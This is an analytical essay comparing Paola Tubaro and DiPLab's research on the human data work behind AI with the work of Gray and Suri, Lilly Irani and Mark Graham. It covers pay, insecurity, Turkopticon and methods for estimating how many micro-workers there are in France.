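# Paola Tubaro's research on AI data work compared with that of Gray and Suri, Irani, and Graham

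## The researchers, the work they study and what they agree on

Paola Tubaro is a sociologist at the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research. She studies data work, the human tasks that produce, label or check the data used to build and run artificial intelligence. With the sociologist Antonio Casilli and the research programme DiPLab (Digital Platform Labor), she has questioned thousands of people who do these tasks in Europe, Latin America and Africa. Other scholars started earlier or took a different approach. Lilly Irani began by studying Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where companies post small paid tasks. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri described the workers for general readers in *Ghost Work* (2019). Mark Graham studies online work across countries, mainly in Africa and South-East Asia.

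### What data workers do

A voice assistant such as Alexa or Siri has to understand the same request from people who speak very differently, and its software learns to do this from recordings of people speaking. For *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) asked workers on Foule Factory, a French platform for small online tasks, about the last task they had done. Many had recorded themselves reading a few short sentences in French. In one variant, they recorded five ways of asking about the weather. The client needs a crowd because it wants different voices, regional accents and slang, with ordinary background noise. A product for the French market also has to recognise the names of French cities.

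Software can learn little from a recording alone. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Where does AI come from?* that other workers write down what the speaker said and add labels, such as tone of voice, mood, gender or age. The program uses many labelled recordings to work out a rule that links recordings to labels, then applies it to new voices. Wrong labels make the rule worse, so a client that wants accuracy may pay several people to label the same item.

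The work continues after the product goes on sale. In 2018 the French team interviewed a transcriber, "J.", who had spent six months working on the French version of a large multinational technology company's assistant. She listened to clips of 3 to 15 seconds, checked the assistant's transcripts against them, and corrected the mistakes. She also tagged any noise that might explain the assistant's errors. Engineers could use her corrections to retrain the assistant. J. knew that people in other European countries were doing the same job in their own languages, under the same guidelines.

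Tubaro and her co-authors call the recording and labelling "AI preparation" and the checking "AI verification". They use a third term, "AI impersonation", for cases where people stand in for an algorithm. Data workers handle many materials besides voices. In *Digital Labour in a Turbulent Era*, Tubaro (2026) gives the examples of filtering violent or illegal content, labelling images and text, and checking a chatbot's answers.

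This work has several names. Around 2020 Tubaro mostly wrote "micro-work", a word coined by analogy with micro-finance by people who hoped that small online tasks would help the poor earn a living. In recent papers she prefers "data work", and she lists "crowdwork" and "ghost work" as other names for it. Strictly, micro-work is data work split into very small tasks, paid by the piece and handed out online. A salaried employee who labels images in an office does data work but not micro-work. Digital labour is a broader category that includes the work of drivers and couriers and, for some authors, the unpaid use of social media.

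Data work spread across borders quickly because a company can send photographs for labelling to anyone with a computer and an internet connection, whereas a passenger needs a driver in the same city. Online freelancers such as designers and programmers also work remotely, but clients choose them by name and give them whole projects, while data workers are anonymous and interchangeable. Nobody has a firm count of data workers. Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024), in *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, cite an estimate of 163 million online workers, but that number includes freelancers and is based on platforms, although some companies recruit data workers without using an open platform.

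### The researchers

Tubaro is a research professor at the CNRS, in its Centre of Research in Economics and Statistics outside Paris. She also publishes on social networks and research methods, and leads several projects on inequality and poverty among online micro-workers. Casilli, a professor of sociology at Télécom Paris, co-founded DiPLab and wrote *Waiting for Robots*, published in French in 2019 and in English in 2025. The two wrote together about eating disorders and the internet before they turned to data work. Most of Tubaro's papers on data work have several authors, usually including Casilli.

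Gray is an anthropologist and Suri a computer scientist, and both were at Microsoft Research when they wrote their book. The book draws on a five-year study of workers in the United States and India.

Irani teaches at the University of California, San Diego. The university's profile, *Lilly Irani*, describes her as an ethnographer of work who trained first as a computer scientist and studies the cultural politics of high-tech work, particularly in South Asia. She also builds software for the workers she writes about.

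Graham is an economic geographer and Professor of Internet Geography at the Oxford Internet Institute. According to his Fairwork profile, *Mark Graham*, he directs Fairwork, a project that scores platforms on how fairly they treat workers. On his University of Oxford page, also titled *Mark Graham*, he says he has led three large multi-country studies of how people at the world's economic margins enter a "planetary labour market".

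### From Mechanical Turk to 2026

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in November 2005. It had built the system to remove duplicates from its own catalogue, and then let other companies post tasks on it. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a human player hidden inside.

The first researchers to study Mechanical Turk workers mostly found Americans with moderate incomes. Ross, Irani and colleagues (2010), in *Who are the Crowdworkers?*, showed how fast this was changing. They posted a short questionnaire on the site as a ten-cent task, repeated it during 2009, and compared the answers with two earlier surveys. The share of respondents who were Indian rose from 5% in November 2008 to 36% a year later. These Indian workers were mostly young, well-educated men, and they relied on the income more than the Americans did. About 27% of them sometimes or always needed it to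 make basic ends meet, compared with about 14% of the Americans. Because respondents chose to take the survey, they may have differed from other workers. The team checked for this by comparing workers who mostly took surveys with those who mostly did other tasks. The two groups were similar in age, gender and education, though the survey-takers were more often American and better off.

Irani's essay "The Cultural Work of Microwork" first appeared in 2013. "Difference and Dependence Among Digital Workers" and the short "Justice for 'Data Janitors'" followed in 2015. By then Graham was studying remote workers in Africa and Asia, including data-entry workers in Kenya. *The Digital Continent*, his book with Mohammad Amir Anwar on African workers who serve clients overseas, came out in 2022.

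*Ghost Work* and DiPLab's study of France both came out in 2019. The French study supplied the material for the 2020 paper that introduced J. DiPLab then used its questionnaires in other countries, and two 2025 papers draw the results together. *Where does AI come from?* traces how companies obtain data work from France, Madagascar and Venezuela, and *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) compares workers in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela. Casilli and Tubaro also co-wrote the report *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025). Tubaro's solo-authored 2026 introduction to *Digital Labour in a Turbulent Era* sets data work in a wider account of platforms, globalisation and inequality.

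### Where they agree

All of these researchers start from the premise that AI depends on human labour. The example that Tubaro and her co-authors use most is ImageNet, the image collection on which deep learning, now the dominant technique in AI, was shown to work well in 2012. The organisers used Mechanical Turk to find and pay the more than 50,000 people who labelled its 14 million pictures. By 2020 computers could tell a dog from another animal fairly easily, and clients were paying people to mark out objects pixel by pixel for self-driving cars and medical images. Now workers grade chatbots. Each time, automating one task created demand for a harder one, but these past cases cannot settle how much human labelling future models will need.

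The researchers also agree that the work pays badly. Casilli and colleagues cite a 2021 International Labour Organization (ILO) estimate that data workers earn an average of US$3.3 an hour and online freelancers US$7.6. The newer survey covers only Egypt.

| Source of the figure | Workers | Average pay per hour (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, November 2009 | Mechanical Turk, United States | 2.30 |
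| Ross and colleagues, November 2009 | Mechanical Turk, India | 1.58 |
| ILO, 2018 | Data workers, North America | 4.70 |
| ILO, 2018 | Data workers, Europe and Central Asia | 3.00 |
| ILO, 2018 | Data workers, Africa | 1.33 |
| ILO, 2021 | Data workers, all countries | 3.3 |
| ILO, 2021 | Online freelancers, all countries | 7.6 |
| Raymond and colleagues, 2025 | Data workers, Egypt | 1.22 |

The table shows a large gap between countries, but not a trend over time, because the surveys used different samples and methods. Ross and colleagues suspected that the gap existed because clients were closing the best-paid tasks to workers outside certain countries. Fifteen years later, Tubaro and colleagues give the same reason and add that competition among workers is fiercer in poorer countries, where the supply of online labour has grown most.

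Egyptian data workers earn slightly more per hour than the national average of $1.01, but their platform income averages $58.76 a month, less than half the minimum wage of about $147. Respondents spend only 12.3 hours a week on platforms, and a full-time worker at the same hourly rate would earn more than the minimum wage. Nearly half of them have another job, so some may not want more hours, but an unreliable flow of tasks is among their main complaints. Raymond and colleagues also compare their hourly figure with $4.43 from the ILO's 2018 survey, which they describe in one place as the average across 75 countries and in another as the average for developing countries. The gap between the two hourly figures should not be read as a fall in pay. The ILO's African figure of $1.33 is a closer comparison, and by that measure pay has changed little.

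The work is insecure because platforms like Mechanical Turk treat workers as independent businesses that make one-off deals, so workers have no claim to a minimum wage or to any tasks next week. Ross and colleagues pointed this out in 2010 and added that clients could refuse to pay for finished work. A Kirkus review that Gray and Suri reprint on their book's website describes their subjects as isolated and facing great uncertainty, without benefits or clear labour laws. In Egypt, the largest group of respondents had monthly earnings that varied by more than their own average over three months, although the researchers counted missing months as zero, which may exaggerate the swings. Workers can also have trouble collecting their pay. One Egyptian worker described a platform that held their pay for 39 days before passing it to PayPal, followed by another wait for the bank card. To collect what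 platforms owed them, 120 respondents had used unofficial go-betweens in the United Arab Emirates.

Three quarters of the Egyptian respondents rely on platforms to pay their bills, and data work is the main source of income for three quarters of the Venezuelans DiPLab surveyed. In 2009, only about 18% of Mechanical Turk's workers said they sometimes or always needed the money to make ends meet. The questions and countries differed, but the old picture of workers earning pocket money during coffee breaks fits DiPLab's respondents poorly.

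Users rarely see any of this labour. People who spoke to the assistant that J. checked did not know she was listening, and she deplored the breach of privacy. There was an outcry when newspapers reported in spring 2019 that humans listen to such recordings. Companies have a commercial reason to keep quiet, since customers who find people behind a supposedly automatic product may feel cheated. The workers often know little about what their tasks are for. One of Tubaro and colleagues' French interviewees had to draw circles around tomatoes in photographs of salads and could not imagine why anyone would want this. Another, given the same task, gathered that it was for a nutrition app.

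Many of these workers have more schooling than the tasks require. In the 2009 survey, 41% of Mechanical Turk's workers had a bachelor's degree and another 18% had a graduate degree. In Egypt, 60% hold a bachelor of science or another technical degree, and one respondent wondered whether to stop mentioning an engineering degree to get work. More than half of the Venezuelans went to university. Brazil is the exception, where as many workers stopped at secondary school as graduated from university. Tubaro and colleagues cite the ILO researchers Uma Rani and Marianne Furrer, who regard this as an inefficient use of skills, above all in countries where skills are scarce. The workers' level of education also undercuts a common excuse for their low pay, that anyone could do the job. Tubaro argues that even when tasks are simple, workers have to learn how to find the good ones, guess what clients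 want and avoid wasting unpaid time.

In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro and her co-authors write that Irani established the role of data work in AI early and that others, including Gray and Suri, have since confirmed it. The 2020 paper takes the word "micro-workers" from Irani. Casilli, speaking for himself in an interview with Wei-Ping Chen, *Platform Labor* (2022), named Gray among colleagues who had strongly influenced how he studies these topics, and called Graham and Irani very important to him. Tubaro and Casilli also contributed a chapter on the labour and the loss of privacy behind voice assistants, *Human Listeners and Virtual Assistants* (2022), to *Digital Work in the Planetary Market*, which Graham edited with Fabian Ferrari.

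## Gray and Suri's ghost work and Tubaro's account of digital labour

### Ghost work

Gray and Suri (2019) call the human labour behind apps, websites and AI systems "ghost work" because companies often hide it on purpose. They illustrate it with a scene they imagined after spending time with such workers. An Uber driver in Chicago has shaved off his beard, so his morning selfie no longer matches the photograph on file, and Uber's software flags his account. The two pictures go to CrowdFlower, a platform for small online tasks, where a woman in Hyderabad compares the faces before a timer runs out and clicks "okay". The driver then picks up his passenger, and neither the driver nor the passenger knows she was involved. Gray and Suri put the real number of these checks at roughly 13,000 a day in the United States, or one in every 100 Uber pickups.

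Gray and Suri began their research in 2013. Over five years their team carried out more than 200 interviews, collected tens of thousands of survey responses and ran dozens of experiments and network analyses. They chose the United States and India because these countries had the most on-demand workers, and they picked four contrasting platforms. Mechanical Turk had set the norms for later marketplaces, and UHRS was Microsoft's internal equivalent. LeadGenius, a start-up whose workers find sales leads, and Amara, a non-profit site for subtitles and translation, showed how a platform might treat people better. Using four platforms makes the findings less likely to reflect the quirks of Mechanical Turk alone, though they still come from only two countries.

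Gray and Suri write that on-demand work is "neither inherently good nor bad", and their interviews support this. Joan, in Houston, makes about $40 in an average ten-hour day, partly by judging whether photographs that users have flagged are obscene. Kumuda, in Chennai, earns about $350 a month, mainly from Mechanical Turk, which makes her the highest earner in her town. Lakshya, in Delhi, turned to UHRS after employers had rejected him for a year, because nobody online could see that he was paralysed.

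Gray and Suri analysed workers' motives using 1,729 survey responses. Between 46% and 71% of workers, depending on the platform, gave money as their main reason. The others wanted to learn something, use their free time or be their own boss. Workers with more education or other sources of income were more likely to give these other reasons, so the freedom that Gray and Suri describe seems greatest for those who need the work least. Workers outside the United States were less likely to put money first, which seems to conflict with the 2009 survey in which Indians on Mechanical Turk needed the income more than Americans did. Gray and Suri suggest that Indians who can afford a computer and an internet connection already have some financial security. The two surveys also asked different questions.

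For Gray and Suri, on-demand work becomes ghost work, whatever the task, when the law leaves it undefined and companies conceal it from the customers who benefit. Workers then have little protection and often nobody to complain to. In *Ghost Work Reader's Guide*, Gray and Suri (2019) cite a national survey they ran with the Pew Research Center, in which 30% of people doing ghost work said they had not been paid for work they had done.

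Gray and Suri use the "paradox of automation's last mile" to explain why this work exists even though companies are trying to automate it. The last mile is the gap between what a computer can do and what a person can do. When engineers automate one task, companies offer new services, and these raise problems that the software cannot yet handle. For example, social media companies had to moderate far more content once the web became popular, and their filters could not reliably tell hate speech from sarcasm. People take the hard cases, engineers use their answers to improve the software, and the workers move on to something else.

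Gray and Suri trace the pattern back to the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, which in the late 1800s paid farm families to hand-make shirt flourishes too delicate for the machines. They are not quite consistent about the future. They write that the desire to eliminate human labour "always generates new tasks for humans", but also, more defensibly, that nobody can be sure whether the last mile will ever end.

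If companies keep needing people at short notice, those people need protection that does not depend on a full-time job. Gray and Suri propose a safety net not tied to the hours or places people work, reputations that workers can take from one platform to another, and penalties for employers who misclassify workers, pay late or do not pay. They also want companies to tell customers when people are involved. Matt Bodie, a legal scholar who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2019, also lists a "good work code", a possible universal basic income, and unions or similar bodies that would match workers with jobs and settle pay disputes. The book's call for a new legal definition of employment frustrated him because Gray and Suri say little more than that it should not centre on full-time work.

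Gray and Suri cite LeadGenius and Amara as evidence that platforms can treat workers better. LeadGenius set a minimum wage, provided mentors and promoted some workers to full-time jobs, and Amara lets people choose between volunteering and paid work. But both had social aims from the start, and a marketplace whose clients come for tasks that cost pennies has much less reason to follow their example unless the law requires it.

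### Digital labour

Tubaro and Casilli write about many of the same workers as Gray and Suri, but they draw on a tradition that began with studies of unpaid activity online. In 2000 the media theorist Tiziana Terranova described building websites and taking part in mailing lists as "free labor". Trebor Scholz, who edited a collection on digital labour in 2012, made a similar point about social media, where companies profit from what users click and share. Marxist writers, especially Christian Fuchs, argued that internet companies exploit this unpaid work.

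Casilli (2017), in *Digital Labor Studies Go Global*, describes digital labour as a continuum of unpaid, "micropaid" and poorly paid tasks. A person who picks out pictures to prove to a website that they are human is also labelling images for Google without pay, while a worker on Mechanical Turk may do much the same for a cent. For Casilli the main difference is the pay, so both count as labour. He puts Uber drivers, social media users and even the owners of connected household devices on the same continuum.

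Casilli answers the objection that people use social media for fun by arguing that users also produce data they never think about, such as records of when and where they logged in, and that companies sell this data. Martin Gibert, who reviewed Casilli's book *Waiting for Robots* for La Vie des idées in 2020, was more impressed by his argument from "click farms". Some businesses pay people to "like" pages, so an ordinary user who likes a page for free gives away something with a market price. But Gibert also thought that Casilli overlooked the value of the free service users get in return. That objection is more relevant to whether companies exploit their users than to whether the users are working, since people can be well rewarded for work.

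In *Digital labour*, Alessandro Gandini (2021) objected that the term had become an "empty signifier", too broad to be useful for analysis or criticism. His examples of broad use include a 2015 text by Casilli and Dominique Cardon and a 2017 article by Graham and colleagues, who applied the term to paid online work. Gandini argues that such broad use strips the term of its original force as a criticism of companies that profit from people's unpaid leisure. He also argues that it blurs an important difference between Mechanical Turk workers and Facebook users. Mechanical Turk workers agree to do defined tasks for money, and the platform controls their work through ratings and algorithms, rather as an employer would, whereas Facebook users have no such arrangement.

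Tubaro took up this objection in her 2026 introduction, pointing out that narrow definitions have drawbacks too, because they can hide what different workers have in common and make it harder to see a new working class or how it might organise. She notes that two recent handbooks also favour a broad view, and then turns to concrete cases, calling the debates over definitions "still fundamental, but somewhat disembodied". This partly answers Gandini's first worry, since Tubaro still treats digital labour as one side of a conflict with capital. She does not directly answer the second, but her own research suffers less from the problem. In their 2020 paper, Tubaro and colleagues complained that other scholars lumped micro-work together with online freelancing, and they studied micro-work separately.

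Tubaro treats "ghost work" as another name for data work, which she considers only one part of digital labour. Gray and Suri use the term differently. Finding sales leads for LeadGenius can be ghost work in their sense even if nobody uses the results to build AI. A person who labels images under a proper contract, for a company that openly credits its staff, does data work but hardly ghost work. Other researchers have narrowed the term as Tubaro does. Williams and Miceli (2023) observe in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* that people use it mainly for data annotation.

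Neither the 2020 paper nor the 2026 introduction explains why Tubaro prefers her own terms. Casilli (2025) comes closest to giving a reason, in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposes the phrase "inconspicuous production" for the part of any job that goes unnoticed, such as a courier's bicycle repairs or a lawyer's filing. He writes that this expands on "ghost work", which he takes to apply specifically to uncredited people who train AI. That is a reason to want a wider concept, but it depends on a narrow reading of Gray and Suri's book, which also covers sales leads and subtitles. Claartje ter Hoeven of Utrecht University, who leads a European study of these workers, said in an interview for WageIndicator Foundation's *Ghostwork* that the word is catchy but that researchers now prefer "datawork", though she did not say why.

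### Preparation, verification and impersonation

In their 2020 paper, Tubaro and colleagues cite the last-mile paradox and "heteromation", Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi's term for automation that still depends on people but pushes them to the margins of the machine. They argue that such accounts give "only the global picture". They wanted to know at which stages companies need people to make AI, and which of those needs will last.

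The French study behind the paper ran in 2017 and 2018. The team posted its questionnaire as a paid task on Foule Factory and received 908 complete responses, although the paper uses only the question about each person's last task. They interviewed 72 of these respondents, another 14 French workers on international platforms and three African workers who served French clients. To learn about the firms, they compiled an inventory of platforms from websites, press kits and industry reports, and interviewed three French clients and platform owners. Combining these sources helps because neither workers nor firms can be relied on for the full picture. The data are good for identifying what kinds of work exist, but they cannot show how common each kind is, and they include only three interviews with firms.

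Tubaro and colleagues had expected to find mostly "AI preparation", the work done before a system is built. For instance, nearly a fifth of respondents had removed personal details from CVs and marked where the names, birth dates and addresses had been. The researchers suspected that the marks would be used to train recruitment software to recognise how a CV is laid out.

The interviews then revealed work that did not fit. Some people did "AI verification", as J. did when she corrected the voice assistant's transcripts. Others scored how well search results matched a request, or corrected text that software had read from scanned documents such as invoices.

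Evidence of "AI impersonation" came mainly from people in the industry. A student told the team about his internship at a start-up that sold luxury travel advice and claimed to generate it automatically from customers' social media. In fact, the company did no machine learning and sent all the work to people in Madagascar. Cost may explain such cases. At the time, clients paid a few dollars to have one image labelled pixel by pixel, and one or two cents to have one put into a simple category. A company that needed powerful computers and skilled engineers as well as labelled data might find it cheaper to pay people to do the whole job.

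Julie Desk, a French start-up that sold an assistant for arranging meetings by email, shows how the three functions connect. For the first eight months there was no algorithm, and the founders impersonated one by answering every request themselves. Data scientists then helped them turn recurring patterns in the requests into code, so the impersonation also served partly as preparation. The resulting software handled 80% of the work correctly, and people corrected the other 20%. Operators also did verification, approving every reply before it went out. Rewriting a bad reply on the spot is arguably both verification and impersonation, and Tubaro and colleagues accept that the functions have no sharp boundaries. The example comes from the company's own blog, and the founders were not micro-workers, so it is less useful for showing who usually performs these functions.

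It is hard to say how widespread impersonation is. Tubaro and colleagues cite a 2019 review by the investment firm MMC Ventures, which found no evidence of AI in about 40% of some 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe. Williams and Miceli treat this figure as evidence of how much human labour companies pass off as AI. The figure does not support that conclusion, because a start-up without AI may be running only ordinary software.

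### Whether the demand will last

Tubaro and colleagues conclude that AI's need for this labour is "structural" and will not disappear as the technology matures, and they give a reason for each function. Developers will keep needing new data because the world changes and clients want more precise results. Someone will always have to check the output, whichever machine learning method produced it. Companies will keep using people in place of software wherever people are cheaper. This conclusion depends on AI continuing to learn statistically from data and on investors continuing to fund it. They add that the work may not remain "micro" or on platforms.

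This is a reasonable argument, but the fieldwork does little to test it. The researchers expected the need to be structural when they began, and they say they were not testing hypotheses in the strict sense. Interviews from a single period cannot show a trend. Their expectations for the future relied partly on a forecast by the industry think tank Cognilytica, which expected the market for producing and labelling data to grow from over $500 million in 2018 to $1.2 billion by 2023. Spending can grow without adding jobs, because software can do more of the labelling.

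Software was already doing some of the labelling in 2020. Workers labelled part of a collection and an algorithm labelled the rest, or software drew rough outlines around the cars in a picture and a worker adjusted them. If software takes over nine images in ten, a client must order ten times as many images to need the same amount of human work. The last-mile paradox gives a reason to expect new orders, but not necessarily enough of them to keep pace with the automation.

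In 2020, Tubaro and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, could only work in specific domains such as games, where a computer can simulate the data. Developers have since used it to train chatbots. In one common method, people compare a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the chatbot to score well with that model. Casilli cites ChatGPT as an example of OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning.

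The paper was wrong about the technology, but the new method supports its argument about labour because it created a new kind of data work. Williams and Miceli report that contractors in the United States earned $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while workers in Kenya earned less than $2 for similar tasks that included sorting descriptions of abuse and torture. But reinforcement learning does not always require human judges. A computer can check the answers to many mathematical problems or test whether a program runs, and developers can have one model grade another.

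In his 2020 review, Gibert asked what would happen to Casilli's account if AI learned without labelled data. Chatbots have made the question more pressing because they learn a great deal by predicting the next word in unlabelled text. Tubaro and colleagues had already argued that even if preparation shrinks, people will still have to verify the results. They may be right, but companies do not have to pay for all of this checking. ChatGPT asks its users to give answers a thumbs up or down, and Williams and Miceli argue that such feedback saves companies millions that they would otherwise spend on workers. By Casilli's definition, these users are doing digital labour, so the demand for labour has lasted, but their corrections could still replace J.'s job.

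Companies may also come to want different workers. Some of the people in ter Hoeven's research label videos of medical procedures, judging, for example, whether a surgeon's hand is shaking. They usually have no medical background. The interview for the WageIndicator Foundation raises the possibility of matching tasks better to workers' skills. If clients did this, they might spend more on human labour overall while giving less work to the generalists who answered the French questionnaire.

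Tubaro and Casilli restate the claim in more recent texts without measuring it. In 2026, Tubaro refers to "growing demand" for human inputs to AI but gives no figures. Casilli argues that systems trained on past data will always need people to help them keep up with new situations and changing social norms. The industry is clearly still buying data work. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) identifies 17 firms that operate across 43 African countries, mostly for clients in North America and Europe. But a single count is not enough to tell whether these firms are hiring more people or fewer. To find out, researchers would have to track paid hours over several years and separate simple labelling from expert work. Until they do, the case for a lasting need for some human judgement is much stronger than the case for lasting micro-work on the scale that Tubaro and her colleagues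 studied.

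## Irani's studies of Mechanical Turk and Tubaro's surveys of other platforms

Lilly Irani has written more about how companies buy data work than about whether demand for it will last. In *The cultural work of microwork*, Irani (2015) argued that Mechanical Turk presented people to programmers as if they were software. This kept the workers out of sight and let their clients think of themselves as innovators rather than managers of cheap labour.

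### People as a computing service

When Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, presented Mechanical Turk at MIT in 2006, he called it "human-as-a-service", a play on "software as a service", which is software that companies rent over the internet. Clients could post tasks on a web page or write code that sent them out automatically, but they never saw who did the work. Each result came back with a string of letters and numbers instead of the worker's name, along with the time the worker had taken. Programmers joked about the "Human API", after the term for a standard way for one program to call on another.

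Clients also managed workers by fixed rules. They often gave several people the same question and took the most common answer as correct. They mixed in questions whose answers they already knew, to catch people clicking at random. They could refuse to pay without giving a reason. Dahn Tamir, who commissioned work on a large scale, told Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the task had, so a worker with a complaint was unlikely to get a reply.

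Sharon Chiarella, the Amazon vice-president in charge of Mechanical Turk, defended this design to Irani. She said that showing so little about workers gave clients fewer decisions to make and prevented discrimination by race or gender. Anonymity did help some workers, as it had helped Lakshya on UHRS. But clients could still filter workers by country. At one meetup, Irani heard young engineers joke about blocking anyone who could answer a question on cricket, to catch Indians who claimed to live elsewhere.

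Irani mainly argues that Mechanical Turk helped its clients in the technology industry keep seeing their work as creative and free of hierarchy. They could pass on the dull tasks that conflicted with this view without feeling like the bosses of a vast, badly paid workforce. Start-ups that sold such labour also had a financial reason to look like technology companies. At an industry panel, an investor who had hoped to be investing in "a technology company and not a labor company" explained that software businesses attract higher valuations.

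Irani based this on four years of taking part in the industry, including three conferences, several formal interviews with executives and many informal conversations. This is good evidence of how prominent people in the business talked, but weaker evidence of how ordinary clients, such as psychologists running surveys, thought. The investor's remark is especially useful because it identifies a reason for companies to play down the labour, whatever their founders privately believe.

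Tubaro and colleagues take the word "micro-workers" from Irani and also cite her on "artificial artificial intelligence", Amazon's phrase for Mechanical Turk, which they read as a promise to use people where AI fell short of expectations. They use the phrase to help explain AI impersonation, which they argue need not involve fraud, since Amazon was open about using people. Irani focuses on how the arrangement gives programmers high status and workers low status. Tubaro and her co-authors concentrate on what the workers contribute to AI and write much less about how clients see themselves.

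### Turkopticon

In 2008 Irani and Six Silberman posted a task on Mechanical Turk that asked workers to draft their own bill of rights. Many who replied complained about low or late pay, arbitrary rejections of their work and clients who never answered. Amazon let clients screen workers by their record but gave workers no similar way to check clients.

Irani and Silberman built Turkopticon to fill that gap and launched it in 2009. Workers reviewed clients, and a browser add-on displayed the reviews alongside the tasks on Amazon's site, so a worker could avoid a client who had cheated others. In *Stories We Tell About Labor*, Irani and Silberman (2016) counted over 55,000 registered users and 287,000 reviews of 42,000 clients.

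The same paper describes problems with the press coverage of Turkopticon. Journalists presented the tool as a clever invention, with headlines such as "Union 2.0", and workers objected that this made them look like helpless victims whom designers had come to rescue. Irani and Silberman call this the "design savior complex". Kristy Milland, who ran a workers' forum, pointed out that articles meant to shock readers with earnings of one or two dollars an hour also showed new employers where to find cheap labour.

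The coverage also left out what workers did for themselves. A worker known as Miku had been running a copy of Turkopticon for use when the main site was slow, and the founders, Irani and Silberman, found out only in 2013. They began to refuse interviews unless journalists also spoke to workers. They also turned down a start-up that wanted to buy the site, because workers had written the reviews that made it valuable.

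Reviews could steer people away from bad clients, but they could not make Amazon change its rules. Workers found it hard to act together because many soon left, the forums sometimes split, and some people distrusted unions or feared losing their accounts. In *Turkopticon*, her account of the project from 2009 to 2024, Irani describes a shift from software to worker organising. Workers and academics produced Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023), a report on problems with the platform. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out of Their Work* cites the group as saying that at least dozens of workers had suddenly lost access to their accounts, and some to money they had already earned.

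Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Krista Pawloski, a Turkopticon organiser whose comments appear in TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*, said the platform had been declining for years. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 Swiss study which estimated that up to 46% of the platform's workers used AI models to do their tasks. The closure leaves Turkopticon without the workplace it was set up to change, but it does not mean that demand for data work has ended. The Next Web's article also names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as companies that now recruit people to train models.

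### Looking beyond Mechanical Turk

By 2020, Tubaro and her co-authors were arguing that researchers paid too much attention to Mechanical Turk, which few people used outside the United States. The criticism is fair, except about India. Casilli and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which 75% of the platform's workers were American and 16% Indian. Amazon contributed to this imbalance by paying most workers outside those two countries in gift cards. Researchers who studied only Mechanical Turk would therefore learn little about data workers in France or Venezuela.

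Tubaro and her colleagues direct this criticism at the research in general, not at Irani. It also does little to weaken Irani's argument, which is about the platform's design and its clients rather than the typical worker. Her account may fit other kinds of platform less well. Appen, for example, screens applicants and manages large orders for its clients. Those clients may know even less about the workers than Mechanical Turk's did, but not because programmers are using code to assign them tasks.

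Irani and DiPLab also use different methods. Irani studied one platform for years and tried to change it. By running Turkopticon, she received criticism from workers that she might never have heard as an outside observer, and at industry events she heard how clients talked among themselves. DiPLab's questionnaires and interviews, mostly in French, Spanish and Portuguese, reveal far more about workers' families, schooling and other jobs, and allow comparisons between countries, but they reveal less about clients.

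### Counting micro-workers in France

Because DiPLab was interested in whole countries, it asked how many people in France do micro-work. In *Counting ‘micro-workers’*, Tubaro, Le Ludec and Casilli (2020) estimated that about 260,000 people had registered with a platform and about 50,000 were active each month. They speculated that about 15,000 were "very active". An earlier working paper, *How many people microwork in France?* (Le Ludec, Tubaro and Casilli, 2019), explains the calculations most fully.

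The team began with seven platforms that together claimed 11 million registered users worldwide. Most gave no figures by country, so the team estimated them from web traffic. For example, 28.9% of monthly visitors to the platform Ferpection came from France, so they assumed that 28.9% of its 50,000 registered users were French. The estimates added up to about 319,000 French registrations and 63,000 monthly visitors. Mechanical Turk accounted for only about 1,250 of the registrations, which supports the complaint about relying on it.

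Some people use several platforms, so these totals count them more than once. In DiPLab's survey on Foule Factory, 16.6% of respondents used more than one, and the average was 1.27 platforms per person. The working paper cut the totals by 16.6%, to 266,000 and 52,000. Dividing them by 1.27, which gives about 251,000 and 49,000, would have been more accurate because a person on three platforms is counted three times. A bigger uncertainty is whether Foule Factory's users are typical. If people comfortable on English-language sites tend to use more platforms, both totals are too high.

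For the "very active" figure, the team borrowed capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose 100 workers on a platform answer a survey. Later 100 workers answer it again, and 20 of them also answered the first time. A fifth of the second group was in the first group, so the first group was probably about a fifth of all the workers, and the platform has about 500:

first sample × second sample ÷ overlap = 100 × 100 ÷ 20 = 500

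This works only if everyone is equally likely to answer. Suppose the platform has 1,000 workers. A hundred of them are always online and have a 40% chance of answering each survey, while the other 900 have a one-in-15 chance. Each survey then gets about 40 answers from the busy workers and 60 from the rest. About 16 busy workers and four others answer both surveys, so the overlap is again 20 and the formula again gives 500, half the true number. The estimate is too low because the busy workers are more likely to answer both times, which increases the overlap.

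Researchers can correct the estimate if they know how much the chances vary. They multiply it by 1 + (variance ÷ average²). In this example the average chance is 0.1 and the variance is 0.01, so the multiplier is 2 and the corrected estimate is 1,000.

On Foule Factory, the two rounds of the survey produced 505 and 492 responses, with 89 people in both. The formula gives 2,792 workers, although the platform advertised 50,000. Le Ludec and colleagues then corrected the estimate in two ways, getting 6,531 from respondents' reports of how many tasks they had done in the past month and 34,166 from figures for how much activity varied on Mechanical Turk. The first corrected estimate is encouragingly close to the 6,958 people who visited the site each month, but the result depends heavily on the correction used. The survey had also told people to answer only once, which may have discouraged some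 from responding in the second round. That would have reduced the overlap and raised the estimates.

In the published article, Tubaro and colleagues kept 2,792 as a loose measure of "very active" workers, since busy people are most likely to appear in both rounds. That is 5.6% of Foule Factory's registered users, and applying the same percentage to all French registrations gives the figure of 15,000. The label "very active" is generous, because although most respondents looked for tasks at least once a week, 62% had done no more than three in the previous month.

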